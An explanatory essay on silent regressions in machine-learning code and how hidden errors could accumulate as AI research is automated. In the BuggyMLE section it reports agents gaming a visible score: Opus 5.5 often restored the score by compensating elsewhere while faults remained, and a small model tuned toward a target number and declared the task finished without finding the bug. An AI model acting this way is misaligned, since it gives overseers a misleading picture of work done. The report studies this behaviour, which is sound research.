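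## Silent regressions in machine-learning code

Running the old and new versions of a function on many inputs catches regressions well when both should give the same answers. Such a simple comparison is rarely possible for code that trains a model, because two correct training runs can produce slightly different models and most changes to training code are meant to alter the result.

### Why the mistakes stay hidden

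Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *BuggyMLE*, planted faults in working machine-learning projects to see whether AI agents could repair them. One of the faults was in a program that learns to recognise dog breeds in photographs. In outline:

```python
model.train()                # belongs inside the loop
for epoch in range(45):
    train_one_pass(model)
    model.eval()
    measure_score(model)
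```

The first line puts the network into training mode, and `model.eval()` switches it to evaluation mode, in which batch normalization stops updating the statistics it uses to rescale numbers inside the network. Because the first line is outside the loop, the network trains in evaluation mode for 44 of its 45 passes over the data. The program still runs and the network still learns, but it performs worse than it should. A programmer tidying the loop could easily make this mistake.

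Such faults go unnoticed partly because training compensates for them. Training adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce the error as far as the surrounding code allows. As a result, a fault that would make an ordinary program produce nonsense may lower a model's accuracy by only a percentage point.

A small loss of accuracy is hard to tell from chance, since runs differ in their random starting weights and in the order of the data. Suppose accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.3 percentage points, and a fault lowers it by $\delta$. By the usual formula, an 80% chance of detecting the fault at the 5% significance level takes about this many runs of each version:

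$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

For a fault that lowers performance by half a point, $n$ is about 6, and for one that lowers it by a tenth of a point, $n$ is about 140. Each of the $n$ runs is a full training run, which for a large model can take weeks on thousands of processors. Routine tests therefore use tiny models and a few training steps, so they miss any fault that takes longer to have an effect.

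The correct result is usually unknown too. A programmer can check a function that averages numbers against an answer worked out by hand, but researchers train a model partly to find out how good it will be. If a bug makes a new method score poorly, the obvious conclusion is that the method doesn't work.

### Scores that are too high or simply wrong

Some faults make a model look better than it is, and a researcher who hopes for an improvement has less reason to question a high score than a low one. One such fault is data leakage, in which a model has access during training or testing to information it would not have in real use. For example, the data for a program that predicts whether patients will return to hospital might include the date of their next admission. The program would score almost perfectly but be useless for new patients. Wu and colleagues dropped 16 of the 200 projects they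 had collected for training agents because every repair attempt on them scored suspiciously high and automated audits flagged possible leakage.

Errors in the evaluation code leave the model unchanged and misreport its quality. Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021), in *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks*, describe one in Keras, a popular interface to Google's machine-learning framework TensorFlow. Keras evaluated data in batches and averaged the batch results, even if the last batch was smaller. With three examples and a batch size of two, the first batch might have an average loss (a measure of error) of 10 and the second, with only one example, a loss of 9. Keras reported

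$$\frac{10 + 9}{2} = 9.5 \quad \text{instead of} \quad \frac{2 \times 10 + 1 \times 9}{3} \approx 9.67$$

The training itself was correct, but anyone choosing between two models by their reported loss could have picked the wrong one.

The error can also be much larger and still not show up during development. In one of the BuggyMLE projects, a planted fault shifted the label numbers by one. The score on the validation data, which developers use to check their progress, stayed at 0.953, while the score on the test data fell to 0.017.

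### The gradient-accumulation error

Averaging batches of unequal size caused a more serious error in training language models. A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and each prediction has a loss. Training averages the loss over a batch of texts, computes the gradient (the direction in which to adjust the weights) and updates the weights. Large batches often don't fit in memory, so gradient accumulation processes several small batches in turn, adds up their gradients and updates the weights once. Hugging Face's documentation page *Gradient accumulation* gives the example of four batches of 8 texts, which should have the same effect as one batch of 32.

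Let small batch $i$ contain $N_i$ predictions with a total loss of $S_i$, and let there be $G$ small batches. The correct loss, and the one that several widely used libraries computed until October 2024, are

$$L_{\text{correct}} = \frac{S_1 + \dots + S_G}{N_1 + \dots + N_G} \qquad L_{\text{old}} = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{S_1}{N_1} + \dots + \frac{S_G}{N_G}\right)$$

The two agree if every batch contains the same number of predictions. Otherwise, the old formula gives too much weight to tokens in short batches. Atry, in *Sum loss instead of mean loss should be used if gradient accumulation*, a report to the developers of Hugging Face's transformers library, used two texts of 11 and 101 tokens, each processed as its own batch. The first token of a text has nothing before it to predict it from, which leaves 10 and 100 predictions. The average losses in this table are made up for illustration:

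| | Short text | Long text |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 10 | 100 |
| Average loss per prediction | 4 | 2 |
| Correct weight of each prediction | 1/110 | 1/110 |
| Old weight of each prediction | 1/20 | 1/200 |
| Correct share of total weight | 9% | 91% |
| Old share of total weight | 50% | 50% |

The correct loss is 240/110, or about 2.18, but the old formula gives 3. More importantly, the old formula gives each prediction in the short text ten times as much influence on the weights as each prediction in the long one.

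In *Bugs in LLM Training*, Daniel and Michael (2024) tracked down the error for their training library, Unsloth. One researcher had noticed it in 2021, and another rediscovered it in October 2024. Daniel and Michael trained with an effective batch of 16 texts, split in five different ways, and found that the loss rose with the number of accumulation steps. Higher precision had not removed the difference, which counted against the popular theory that rounding caused it. When they took out the division by the number of tokens, the loss curves matched, so the division had to be the cause.

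They also compared the trained weights with those from full-batch training. The distance grew from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as the number of steps increased, while rounding alone accounted for about 0.007. These figures confirm that the error changed the models, but they don't measure how much worse the models became at any task. Daniel and Michael's proof that the old formula always gives a higher loss holds only if every text has the same total loss. If the short text in the table had an average loss of 1, the old formula would give 1.5, lower than the correct 1.91.

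### Why the error survived, and what the fix broke

Atry's report described the error correctly before the fix. The maintainers replied that the library already divided the loss by the number of accumulation steps, and that training with and without accumulation gave the same results in automatic tests. They also doubted that the difference would be large, and did not want to change how every model computed its loss. Another user wrote that accumulation had given much worse results than a large batch. The discussion stopped, and the report was automatically marked as stale. The tests probably passed because their examples were all the same length, in which case the two formulas agree.

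This may never have been a regression in the library itself, since nothing indicates that the calculation was ever correct. But it was a regression for any researcher who switched from one batch of 16 texts to 16 batches of one to save memory, because their training had been correct before the switch.

The repair caused a regression. The corrected library skips dividing by the number of accumulation steps when it has a token count to divide by instead. But it did not pass that count to the separate code for label smoothing, an option that discourages a model from being overconfident. With this option on, neither part of the program divided correctly, and in a test with eight accumulation steps the gradients were about nine times too large. Adam, the most common training algorithm, largely cancels out a constant factor in the gradients, so a model could still train reasonably well.

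In the forum thread *Bug in gradient accumulation training_step in huggingface Trainer?*, a user of a version released after the fix reported a much larger loss with accumulation than without. mmathew23, a contributor to Unsloth, reported that the loss was too small for some models, including Gemma 3, because transformers divided it by the number of steps after Unsloth had already scaled it.

The new token count was still slightly too high. In May 2026, more than a year and a half after the original repair, a change titled *Fix `num_items_in_batch` over-counting for causal LM losses* stopped transformers from counting the first token of each text. Before the change, the library would have divided by 112 instead of 110 in Atry's example. The change lists an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, as a co-author.

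### Communication between processors

The same arithmetic can go wrong when many processors train one model together. Each processor usually holds a copy of the model and handles its own share of the batch. The processors then combine their gradients so that all copies make the same update. Suppose one processor has 10 tokens to predict and another has 100. If each computes its own average and they share only those averages, each token on the first processor again counts ten times as much as each token on the second. To avoid this, the processors also have to exchange their token counts. Daniel and Michael warn that the accumulation error they describe affects training on several processors for this reason.

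A worse fault would be to leave some of the weights out of the exchange. Each processor would then update those weights using only its own data, and the copies would drift apart. Nothing would crash, because every copy would still be a valid network. A test on a single processor could not reveal either fault.

### Silent bugs in Keras and TensorFlow

Most researchers do not write their own training software from scratch, so a fault in a shared framework can affect thousands of projects. Tambon and colleagues searched 1,168 closed bug reports about Keras for faults that gave wrong behaviour without a crash, a hang or an error message. Three reviewers read the reports and kept only bugs that someone had reproduced and the developers had fixed. That left 77:

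| Effect | Share of the 77 bugs |
|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 29.9% |
| Wrong parameter setting | 20.8% |
| Wrong displayed message | 19.5% |
| Model changed by saving or reloading | 13.0% |
| Wrong output shape | 7.8% |
| Slower running or excess memory use | 5.2% |
| Wrong model structure | 3.9% |

Some of these bugs were harmless, such as a progress bar that filled the screen with equals signs. But 19 of the bugs in calculation and in saving or reloading were at the most severe of four levels, meaning they completely changed the model's results. In one case, a small model's accuracy fell from 100% to 50% after the user saved and reloaded it. In another, a user set the learning rate to zero during training, which should have frozen the weights, but Keras kept changing them.

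Some of the 77 may not have been regressions, but at least one clearly was. After about 3,300 calls to the same evaluation function, TensorFlow 2 was using 1,508 MB of memory, while TensorFlow 1 had stayed at 176 MB.

The 77 bugs make up 6.6% of the reports, but this share is a poor measure of how common silent bugs are, because users almost always notice a crash but have to become suspicious of a silent bug before they report it. Tambon and colleagues point out that users who get a strange result may well blame their own code first.

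### Miscomputation in the PyTorch compiler

A compiler for machine learning translates a model's code into a faster form that should give the same results. Its output can therefore be checked against the original code's, whereas most training code has no such reference. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that wrong results are common anyway. In the year to April 2025, 19.2% of the high-priority issues in the PyTorch framework were about its compiler, `torch.compile`, silently producing wrong outputs, and 19.6% were about the compiler crashing. One of the silent bugs kept a training run of the language model OLMo from converging on a good solution.

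Li and colleagues analysed 116 confirmed bugs of this kind. The following example is adapted from one of them, with different names:

```python
class Reader(torch.nn.Module):
    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__()
        self.numbers = torch.tensor([2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7])
        self.position = -1

    def forward(self):
        self.position += 1
        return self.numbers[self.position]
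```

Six calls to the model should have returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, but the compiled version returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5. To save time, the compiler reuses previously compiled code if nothing relevant has changed, but its check did not track `self.position`, so it reused outdated code. A test that called the model four or fewer times would have passed.

Li and colleagues then ran five automatic testing tools on the versions of PyTorch that contained 77 of these bugs. Together, the tools caught 26. They missed all 15 bugs in the stage where the compiler works out which operations a model performs. Four of those need special checks, such as running the compiled model repeatedly, while the tools compare the two versions of the model only once. Most of the others involve kinds of code that the tools rarely generate.

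The tools may have found bugs outside the 77, so 26 out of 77 is not their overall detection rate. Better tests evidently help, though. Li and colleagues had a language model alter existing tests to resemble the conditions that had triggered past bugs. The altered tests exposed 23 new bugs. PyTorch's developers confirmed all of them and gave 14 high priority.

### Repairing faults in whole projects

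Wu and colleagues did not have to rely on bug reports, because they planted the faults themselves. They started from 22 past competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model, and wrote a working project of several files for each. They then proceeded as follows:

1. An AI agent explored the clean project and planted faults wherever they seemed plausible, from data loading to the final output. It often added a comment that gave a reasonable-sounding justification.
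2. Automatic checks ran the whole project. The faults had to crash it or worsen its score by more than three standard deviations of the normal variation between runs, or by at least 10% where that variation was unknown. If they did not, the agent could try again up to five times.
3. A second agent removed faults until the original score returned. It then added each fault separately to the clean project and measured its effect.

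Of the first 364 faults, 97 did not materially change the test score on their own. Wu and colleagues removed nearly all of these and made versions of each project with about one, five and ten faults. For the hardest version, they roughly doubled the code and planted 23 to 60 faults.

The agents under test received the faulty project and the clean project's score, but no list of faults. A full repair had to recover at least 99% of that score without bypassing the affected code, and a language model acting as judge had to confirm that every fault was gone. Across 14 models, the best rate of full repair fell from 95% to 9%. The two strongest models did as follows:

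| Faults per project | Opus 5.5: full repairs | Opus 5.5: faults fixed | Sonnet 5.5: full repairs | Sonnet 5.5: faults fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.5% | 95.5% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| 5 | 31.8% | 82.7% | 27.3% | 77.3% |
| 10 | 13.6% | 80.9% | 31.8% | 84.1% |
| 23–60 | 9.1% | 54.9% | 0.0% | 86.3% |

Much of the fall occurs because a project counts as complete only if every fault is fixed. If an agent fixes each fault with a probability of 0.809, independently of the others, it will fix all ten in $0.809^{10}$, or 12%, of projects, which is close to Claude Opus 5.5's 13.6%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 fixed 86.3% of the faults in the hardest projects but completed none of them. Each level has only 22 projects, so the 9.1% is two projects.

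In the projects with ten faults, Opus 5.5 recovered the score in 64% of cases but fixed every fault in only 14%. It often made up for the remaining faults by improving the model elsewhere. A team that checked only the score would have accepted those repairs, and the remaining faults could have caused trouble later, for instance when someone replaced the part that compensated for them.

### Chasing noise instead of the fault

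All the models that Wu and colleagues examined fault by fault were worse at repairing faults that left the validation score unchanged. In one project, which detects insults in online comments, the only fault was that `submit.py` added random noise to the final predictions. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model without extra training for this task, had been told to expect a validation score of 0.809. The score was 0.804, and the model treated the difference as the symptom of the bug. It spent 43 turns adjusting how the program converts text into numbers, then declared the task finished without ever opening `submit.py`. The final score was 72% of what it should have been.

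The 0.809 was the clean project's score on the test data, so there was no reason for the validation score to match it exactly. After Wu and colleagues trained the same model on other faulty projects, it read the code that produces the predictions, found the noise by turn 6 and finished in 12 turns. Stronger models would also make this mistake less often, since Opus 5.5 repaired 21 of the 22 projects with a single fault. But any agent that works from a visible score has the same incentive to tune whatever changes that score.

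The planted faults seem fairly realistic. A machine-learning practitioner judged 27 of 30 randomly chosen faults to be plausible in real projects, and the faults that a language model rated most realistic were also the hardest to repair. But the experiment was easier than ordinary research because the agents knew that something was wrong and what score the correct code would reach. The checks were also more likely to keep faults that clearly affected the score, which left out many of the subtle ones that would be hardest to notice in practice. On the other hand, few real projects acquire dozens of serious faults at once.

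### Three changes to Claude Code

Silent regressions also get past the checks at leading AI companies. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) explains why users of its coding agent had complained for weeks that Claude was getting worse. The company traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

| Change | In effect | Purpose | Result |
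|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Users found Claude less intelligent |
| Old reasoning cleared when a user resumed an idle session | 26 March to 10 April | Lower cost of resuming | Claude kept losing its earlier reasoning |
| New instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | Less wordy output | Worse code |

The first change was a deliberate trade-off. Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits. The company reversed the change when users said they preferred the old setting.

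The second was a silent regression in the strict sense. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so that Claude can later see why it made an edit. It also caches recent conversations, which makes the next request cheaper, but the cached copy expires after a period of inactivity. Anthropic therefore had the program remove old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program removed it again at every later turn of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users saw it repeat itself and make odd choices. The repeated removals also stopped the cache from working, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

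This bug went undetected through several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

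The third change added an instruction to use at most 25 words between actions and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, Anthropic removed the instructions line by line and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company withdrew the instruction immediately.

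The first two changes overlapped for about twelve days, and the third came shortly after Anthropic fixed the second. Each affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general but inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but could not at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and neither its evaluations nor internal use reproduced the problems. It says that specific examples sent in by users made the diagnosis possible.

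Anthropic later reran its automated reviewer on the pull requests that had introduced the caching bug. With access to all the relevant code repositories, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. This suggests that newer models can catch regressions that earlier ones miss, but the evidence is a single bug, and the account does not include a false-alarm rate for Opus 4.7. Anthropic has since begun giving its reviewer access to more repositories. It also plans to have more staff use the public version and to test every change to the instructions more broadly.

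It is unclear from the account whether a person or an AI wrote the faulty code, so it is not evidence about the error rate of AI-written changes. It also concerns a product rather than model training. But research agents depend on the same kind of software, and an agent that loses the reasons for its earlier edits is more likely to undo or contradict them.

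## How errors accumulate and whether they would slow automated research

A company that automates its research will merge thousands of changes, so even a low regression rate can add up. The simplest calculation assumes that every change carries the same risk and that the risks are independent. If $q$ is the probability that a change causes a regression, the probability that $n$ changes in a row cause none is

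$$(1-q)^n$$

With $q$ at 1%, a team has an 82% chance of making 20 clean changes in a row and a 37% chance of making 100. For 1,000 changes the chance is about 1 in 23,000.

The formula also works backwards. In SWE-CI, where agents developed a project over as many as 20 rounds, the best model finished 76% of its tasks without ever breaking a passing test, and most models finished fewer than 25%. If every task had used all 20 rounds, the regression rates per round would be

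$$1 - 0.76^{1/20} \approx 1.4\% \qquad\qquad 1 - 0.25^{1/20} \approx 6.7\%$$

These rates are lower bounds, because some tasks ended early. If the typical task took 10 rounds, the rates would be 2.7% and 12.9%. Differences between tasks also lower the estimate. Suppose an agent never causes a regression on half of its tasks and causes one in 14% of rounds on the other half. Its average rate is 7%, but the formula gives 3.2%, because the easy tasks raise the share of clean results.

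### The half-life model

Toby Ord, a philosopher, applied similar arithmetic to whole tasks in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. He used METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, for which METR knew how long a skilled human needs. Agents succeed less often on longer tasks. Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, which statisticians call a constant hazard rate. If $T_{50}$ is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, its success rate on a task of length $t$ is

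$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

$T_{50}$ then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. For an 80% success rate, the task must be about a third as long as $T_{50}$, and for 99%, about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 50% on tasks of 59 minutes and 80% on tasks of 15 minutes. This ratio is a quarter, and its difference from the predicted third is within the margin of error.

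Ord took the good fit as a sign that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one subtask fails the whole task, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. Humans did not follow the same curve. They succeeded at about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half, so a constant hazard rate would predict 6% success on 12-hour tasks, but they still succeeded at more than 20%. People may be better at correcting their mistakes, or the average may mix strong and weak participants, with the strong ones supplying most of the successes on long tasks.

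In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to the same kind of data:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^k}$$

With $k = 1$ this is the half-life model, and with $k$ below 1 the hazard falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found $k$ below 1 for every model, usually around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. The formula then gives these success rates:

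| Task length | Constant hazard ($k=1$) | Agents ($k=0.6$) | Humans ($k=0.37$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of $T_{50}$ | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| $T_{50}$ | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Eight times $T_{50}$ | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

So agents do better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicted and worse on short ones. A falling hazard could mean that agents become more careful as they work, but it would also appear if some tasks were much harder than others, because an agent that has lasted a long time is probably working on an easy one.

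The correction makes high reliability look harder to reach. With $k = 0.6$, an agent reaches 99% only on tasks about 1/1,200 as long as $T_{50}$. But another curve fits the data slightly better and gives a 99% length about 20 times longer, and Ord concludes that nobody knows which curve is right. Software teams usually need reliability this high, in the range where the data are least informative.

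All these curves describe a single task that either succeeds or fails. In a software project, work continues with the regression in the code, and someone may later find and repair it. Over months, the number of regressions in the code at any one time matters more than the chance of having none.

### The stock of hidden regressions

Call a regression hidden from the moment it escapes the checks until someone finds it, and let $L$ be the number of hidden regressions in the code. A simple model needs four other quantities:

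- $N$ is the number of changes the team merges each week.
- $q$ is now the escape rate.
- $f$ is the share of hidden regressions that the team finds and repairs each week.
- $r$ is the share of repairs that cause another escaped regression.

Each week the changes add $Nq$ hidden regressions, the repairs remove $fL$, and faulty repairs put back $rfL$. The stock stops growing when additions and removals are equal:

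$$Nq + rfL = fL \quad\Rightarrow\quad L = \frac{Nq}{f(1-r)}$$

Take 1,000 changes a week, an escape rate of 1%, and one faulty repair in a hundred. For the discovery rate, take 5.4% a week, which means that half of all regressions come to light within 88 days, the median delay in Foresight-SWE. The stock then settles at

$$L = \frac{1{,}000 \times 0.01}{0.054 \times 0.99} \approx 190$$

At eight times the volume, with everything else unchanged, it settles at about 1,500. Getting halfway there takes around 13 weeks, so a team that suddenly speeds up will not see the full effect for months.

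These inputs are illustrative and do not come from a real project. The escape rate is lower than the 2% to 10% estimated earlier for the agents of 2025. At 1,000 changes a week, that range would give between 370 and 1,900 hidden regressions. The discovery rate is probably too high, because the 88 days cover only defects that somebody eventually found. The share of faulty repairs has little effect at these levels. Even if one repair in five caused another regression, the number of hidden regressions would rise only from about 190 to 230.

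A total of 1,500 may also be less serious than it sounds. If eight times as many changes produce eight times as much code, the number of hidden regressions per line of code stays the same.

The model treats all regressions alike, but some are much harder to find. Suppose that nine of the ten new regressions each week are obvious, and that the team finds half of the remaining obvious ones every week. The tenth is silent, and silent regressions have a half-life of three years, roughly the time between the first report of the gradient-accumulation error in 2021 and its repair. The number of obvious regressions in the code levels off at about 18. The number of silent ones reaches nearly 50 after one year and eventually about 230, so they come to make up most of the total even though they are only a tenth of new regressions.

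### Errors that cause further errors

A hidden regression can also lead to new ones. In SWE-Maintain, for example, an agent copied the defect in its own earlier function into the next one it wrote. To include this effect, suppose each hidden regression raises the escape rate of every later change by a small amount $c$. The escape rate becomes $q + cL$, and the stock settles where

$$N(q + cL) = f(1-r)L \quad\Rightarrow\quad L = \frac{Nq}{f(1-r) - Nc}$$

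As $Nc$ approaches $f(1-r)$, the denominator shrinks towards zero and the stock becomes very large. The threshold is

$$Nc = f(1-r)$$

The stock of errors grows without limit if the average hidden regression causes at least one more, through later changes or a faulty repair, before someone removes it. Additions then always exceed removals. Epidemics have the same kind of threshold.

With the earlier numbers, suppose each hidden regression causes another in one change out of 100,000, so that $c = 0.00001$:

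| Changes per week | Hidden regressions if errors cause no others | Hidden regressions with $c = 0.00001$ | Repairs per 1,000 changes with $c = 0.00001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 190 | 230 | 12 |
| 4,000 | 750 | 3,000 | 40 |
| 5,000 | 940 | 14,500 | 156 |
| 8,000 | 1,500 | No limit | No limit |

The threshold is about 5,350 changes a week. A team well below it would barely notice that errors were causing more errors, and could then get into serious trouble by doing more of the same work each week.

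Nobody has measured $c$, and it probably does not stay constant as a project grows. A hidden regression affects changes that build on the faulty code. If eight times as many changes are spread over eight times as much code, any one regression affects a smaller share of them, so $c$ falls to about an eighth of its value and $Nc$ stays the same. The danger is greatest when many agents work on the same shared code, such as the training library that all of a company's experiments use. But a fault there also affects more people and programs, which gives the company more chances to notice it. No real project would follow the formula to infinity, because its developers would stop adding features long before every change was faulty.

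### The case that regressions would limit automated research

An argument that accidental errors will hold back automated AI research needs four premises:

1. The number of changes grows faster than the capacity to check them.
2. Regressions that escape the checks stay in the code for a long time.
3. Hidden regressions cause further regressions.
4. Repairs therefore take up a growing share of the work.

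There is good evidence that volume has outgrown human checking. Besides the eightfold rise in merged code per engineer, Anthropic reports that GitHub, where most of the world's software projects keep their code, recorded about one billion commits in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026. The company connects its own review bottleneck to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing by which the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the whole. If review takes a fifth of the work and everything else becomes eight times as fast, the total speed-up is

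$$\frac{1}{0.2 + 0.8/8} \approx 3.3$$

Even if everything else took no time at all, the speed-up could not exceed 5.

But checking can be automated too. An AI reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the claude.ai website. If it also stopped a third of the regressions that now escape, the stock of 1,500 in the example would fall to 1,000, still more than five times the level before the rise in volume. The bugs in the test were also serious enough to cause an incident, so the result is weak evidence of how well the reviewer catches bugs that nobody noticed.

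The premise that regressions persist is true of only some kinds. The gradient-accumulation error, which caused no crashes, lasted for years, but people tend to notice damaging errors quickly. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little other guidance. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that the same work would take a person two to three days.

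The least certain premise is that errors cause further errors often enough to matter. In cases where an agent's earlier code passed its tests, SWE-Maintain found no clear harm to later tasks, while CodeThread found some harm. Neither experiment ran long enough to show whether the number of faults levels off or keeps growing.

Newer models also cause fewer regressions, which weakens the argument. The escape rate has to halve three times to offset an eightfold rise in volume. Forethought infers from METR's data that agents' hazard rate had been halving every seven months. If escaped regressions fell at that pace, three halvings would take 21 months. Anthropic says that the length of task agents can complete now doubles about every four months. If the escape rate halved that quickly, three halvings would take about a year. The eightfold rise in Anthropic's merged code took roughly two years,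 so better models could in principle have kept the stock of escaped regressions level.

That comparison favors the models. METR scores its tasks automatically, so a task still counts as a success if the agent causes a regression that the scoring misses. Anthropic's figures have a similar weakness. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding sessions reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. But another copy of Claude judged success, partly by whether the user had to correct anything, and users can't correct regressions they haven't noticed. People also give stronger agents larger jobs, and larger changes cause more regressions.

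### How much of the work would be repair

The last premise does not follow from the others as easily as it seems to. Without errors that cause others, the number of repairs each week is

$$fL = \frac{Nq}{1-r}$$

In the long run, the number of repairs per change does not depend on how quickly the team finds regressions. A slow search leaves more regressions in the code at any one time, but the team eventually repairs them as fast as they arrive. With an escape rate of 1%, the team makes about 10 repairs for every 1,000 changes, whether it merges 1,000 or 8,000 a week. For repairs to take half of all effort, each one would have to take about 100 times as much effort as an ordinary change.

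Some repairs do take that much work. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the caching bug in Claude Code, a fault in one small feature. An employee quoted in its report describes days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". But repair would take a steadily growing share of the work only if the escape rate rose, if bugs became harder to diagnose as the code grew, or if errors caused enough further errors to bring the project near the threshold. In the last case the change is abrupt, as in the table above, where repairs per 1,000 changes rise from 40 to 156 when the weekly volume grows by only a quarter.

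Agents can also reduce the human labor that repairs require. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors in the company's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. That is little more than a working day per fix, so most of the fixes were probably not very hard, but there were too many for anyone to have started.

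The Anthropic example is strong evidence against the idea that known faults must pile up for lack of labour, but weaker evidence about hidden faults. Errors in a programming interface usually produce a message that someone can count, which is how Anthropic could measure a thousandfold drop, whereas agents must discover a silent regression before they can repair it. A single clean-up also has only a temporary effect, and a lasting reduction requires fewer escapes or faster discovery. In the example with 1,500 regressions, if a team removed them all and then carried on as before, half that number would build up again in about 13 weeks.

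Current models may be worse at debugging, the difficult part of this work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes recent reports from AI companies in which models outperformed humans who had 8 to 40 hours on optimization problems, but passed few tests of complex debugging. If that gap persists, agents will be better at producing changes than at finding out why a change failed.

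### Two experiments with repeated improvement

Some experiments have already let AI systems build on their own work for several rounds. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a system called AIDE² rewrote the code of a research agent for eight days. The underlying language model stayed the same, and only the program that directs its search and memory changed. Each round worked as follows:

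1. An agent proposed a rewrite of the best version so far.
2. The rewritten agent worked on a set of AI research tasks with a fixed budget.
3. The system graded its solutions on data that the agent had not seen.
4. The rewrite became the new starting point only if its grade beat the old one.

The system accepted seven of 99 proposals. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years. In two further runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites. Some proposals were too buggy to grade, but they did no lasting damage because the next round started from the last good version. So automated research can make progress despite a high rate of faulty changes if it discards them reliably.

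To get this protection, the system used far more resources to test each candidate than to propose it, and it discarded more than nine tenths of its proposals. It also judged each rewrite by a single average, so a rewrite that improved one ability and damaged another could pass. This may have happened, since on two of four outside benchmarks the version accepted at step 47 did better than the final version from step 85, although both beat the original on all four. Srikanth and colleagues consider some variation of this kind normal for an average over such different tasks, and chance may explain part of it.

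The second experiment had no such gate. For *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave ten AI agents the same unfinished language model and six days to turn it into a useful assistant. The agents then received people's votes on their models' answers and had three more days to improve the models. The researchers scored progress on a scale from 0, for the unfinished model, to 100, for a version trained by the chip company NVIDIA.

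In the second round, people rated eight of the ten models higher than before, after adjusting for answer length and formatting. The median gain on benchmarks was only 2 points, and only six models improved. MiniMax M3.1 Flash's model fell by 18 points, largely because the scoring programs require a set format at the end of each answer and the model often no longer used it. Its score on a test of harmful assistance also rose from 2.6 to 24.5, where higher is worse.

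The loss of the answer format resembles a regression in code. The model's answers may have been correct as often as before, but programs that relied on the old format could no longer use them. The researchers found the loss by running the same 20 benchmarks after both rounds. The agent's instructions did not mention safety, so an agent that checked only what it had been told to improve would probably have missed the rise in harmful answers.

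Both experiments lasted days and involved much less code than an AI company maintains. But they show that rounds of automated improvement can produce both gains and damage, and that the outcome depends heavily on what the system tests before it builds on each round's results.

### What current forecasts assume about errors

Most forecasts of automated AI research give little attention to accumulated mistakes. Among the companies, Anthropic comes closest to addressing them, in a report that discusses code quality, automated review and the human review bottleneck. Anthropic says that many of its staff considered Claude's code worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, and it expects the code to be better within a year. The report includes a scenario in which progress stalls because of limits on research judgement, computing power, energy or chip production, which Anthropic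 considers unlikely. Anthropic also warns that rare cases of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what developers intend, could compound as models build their successors, but it does not apply the same reasoning to ordinary bugs.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but believe that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects on society. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers written by frontier agents. This distinction is relevant to the accumulation of faulty code, although their argument does not rest on it. Agents can fix a failing test quickly because the test confirms the fix, but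 silent regressions belong with the open-ended tasks because no test reveals them.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, brought together experts from companies, government and universities in July 2025. In the resulting report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), they did not agree on whether progress would accelerate or level off. The report describes four possibilities:

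- Automation feeds on itself and progress explodes.
- Automation increases, but each further gain becomes too hard and progress fizzles out.
- Tasks that AI cannot do limit the overall speed, as in Amdahl's law.
- Progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only humans can do.

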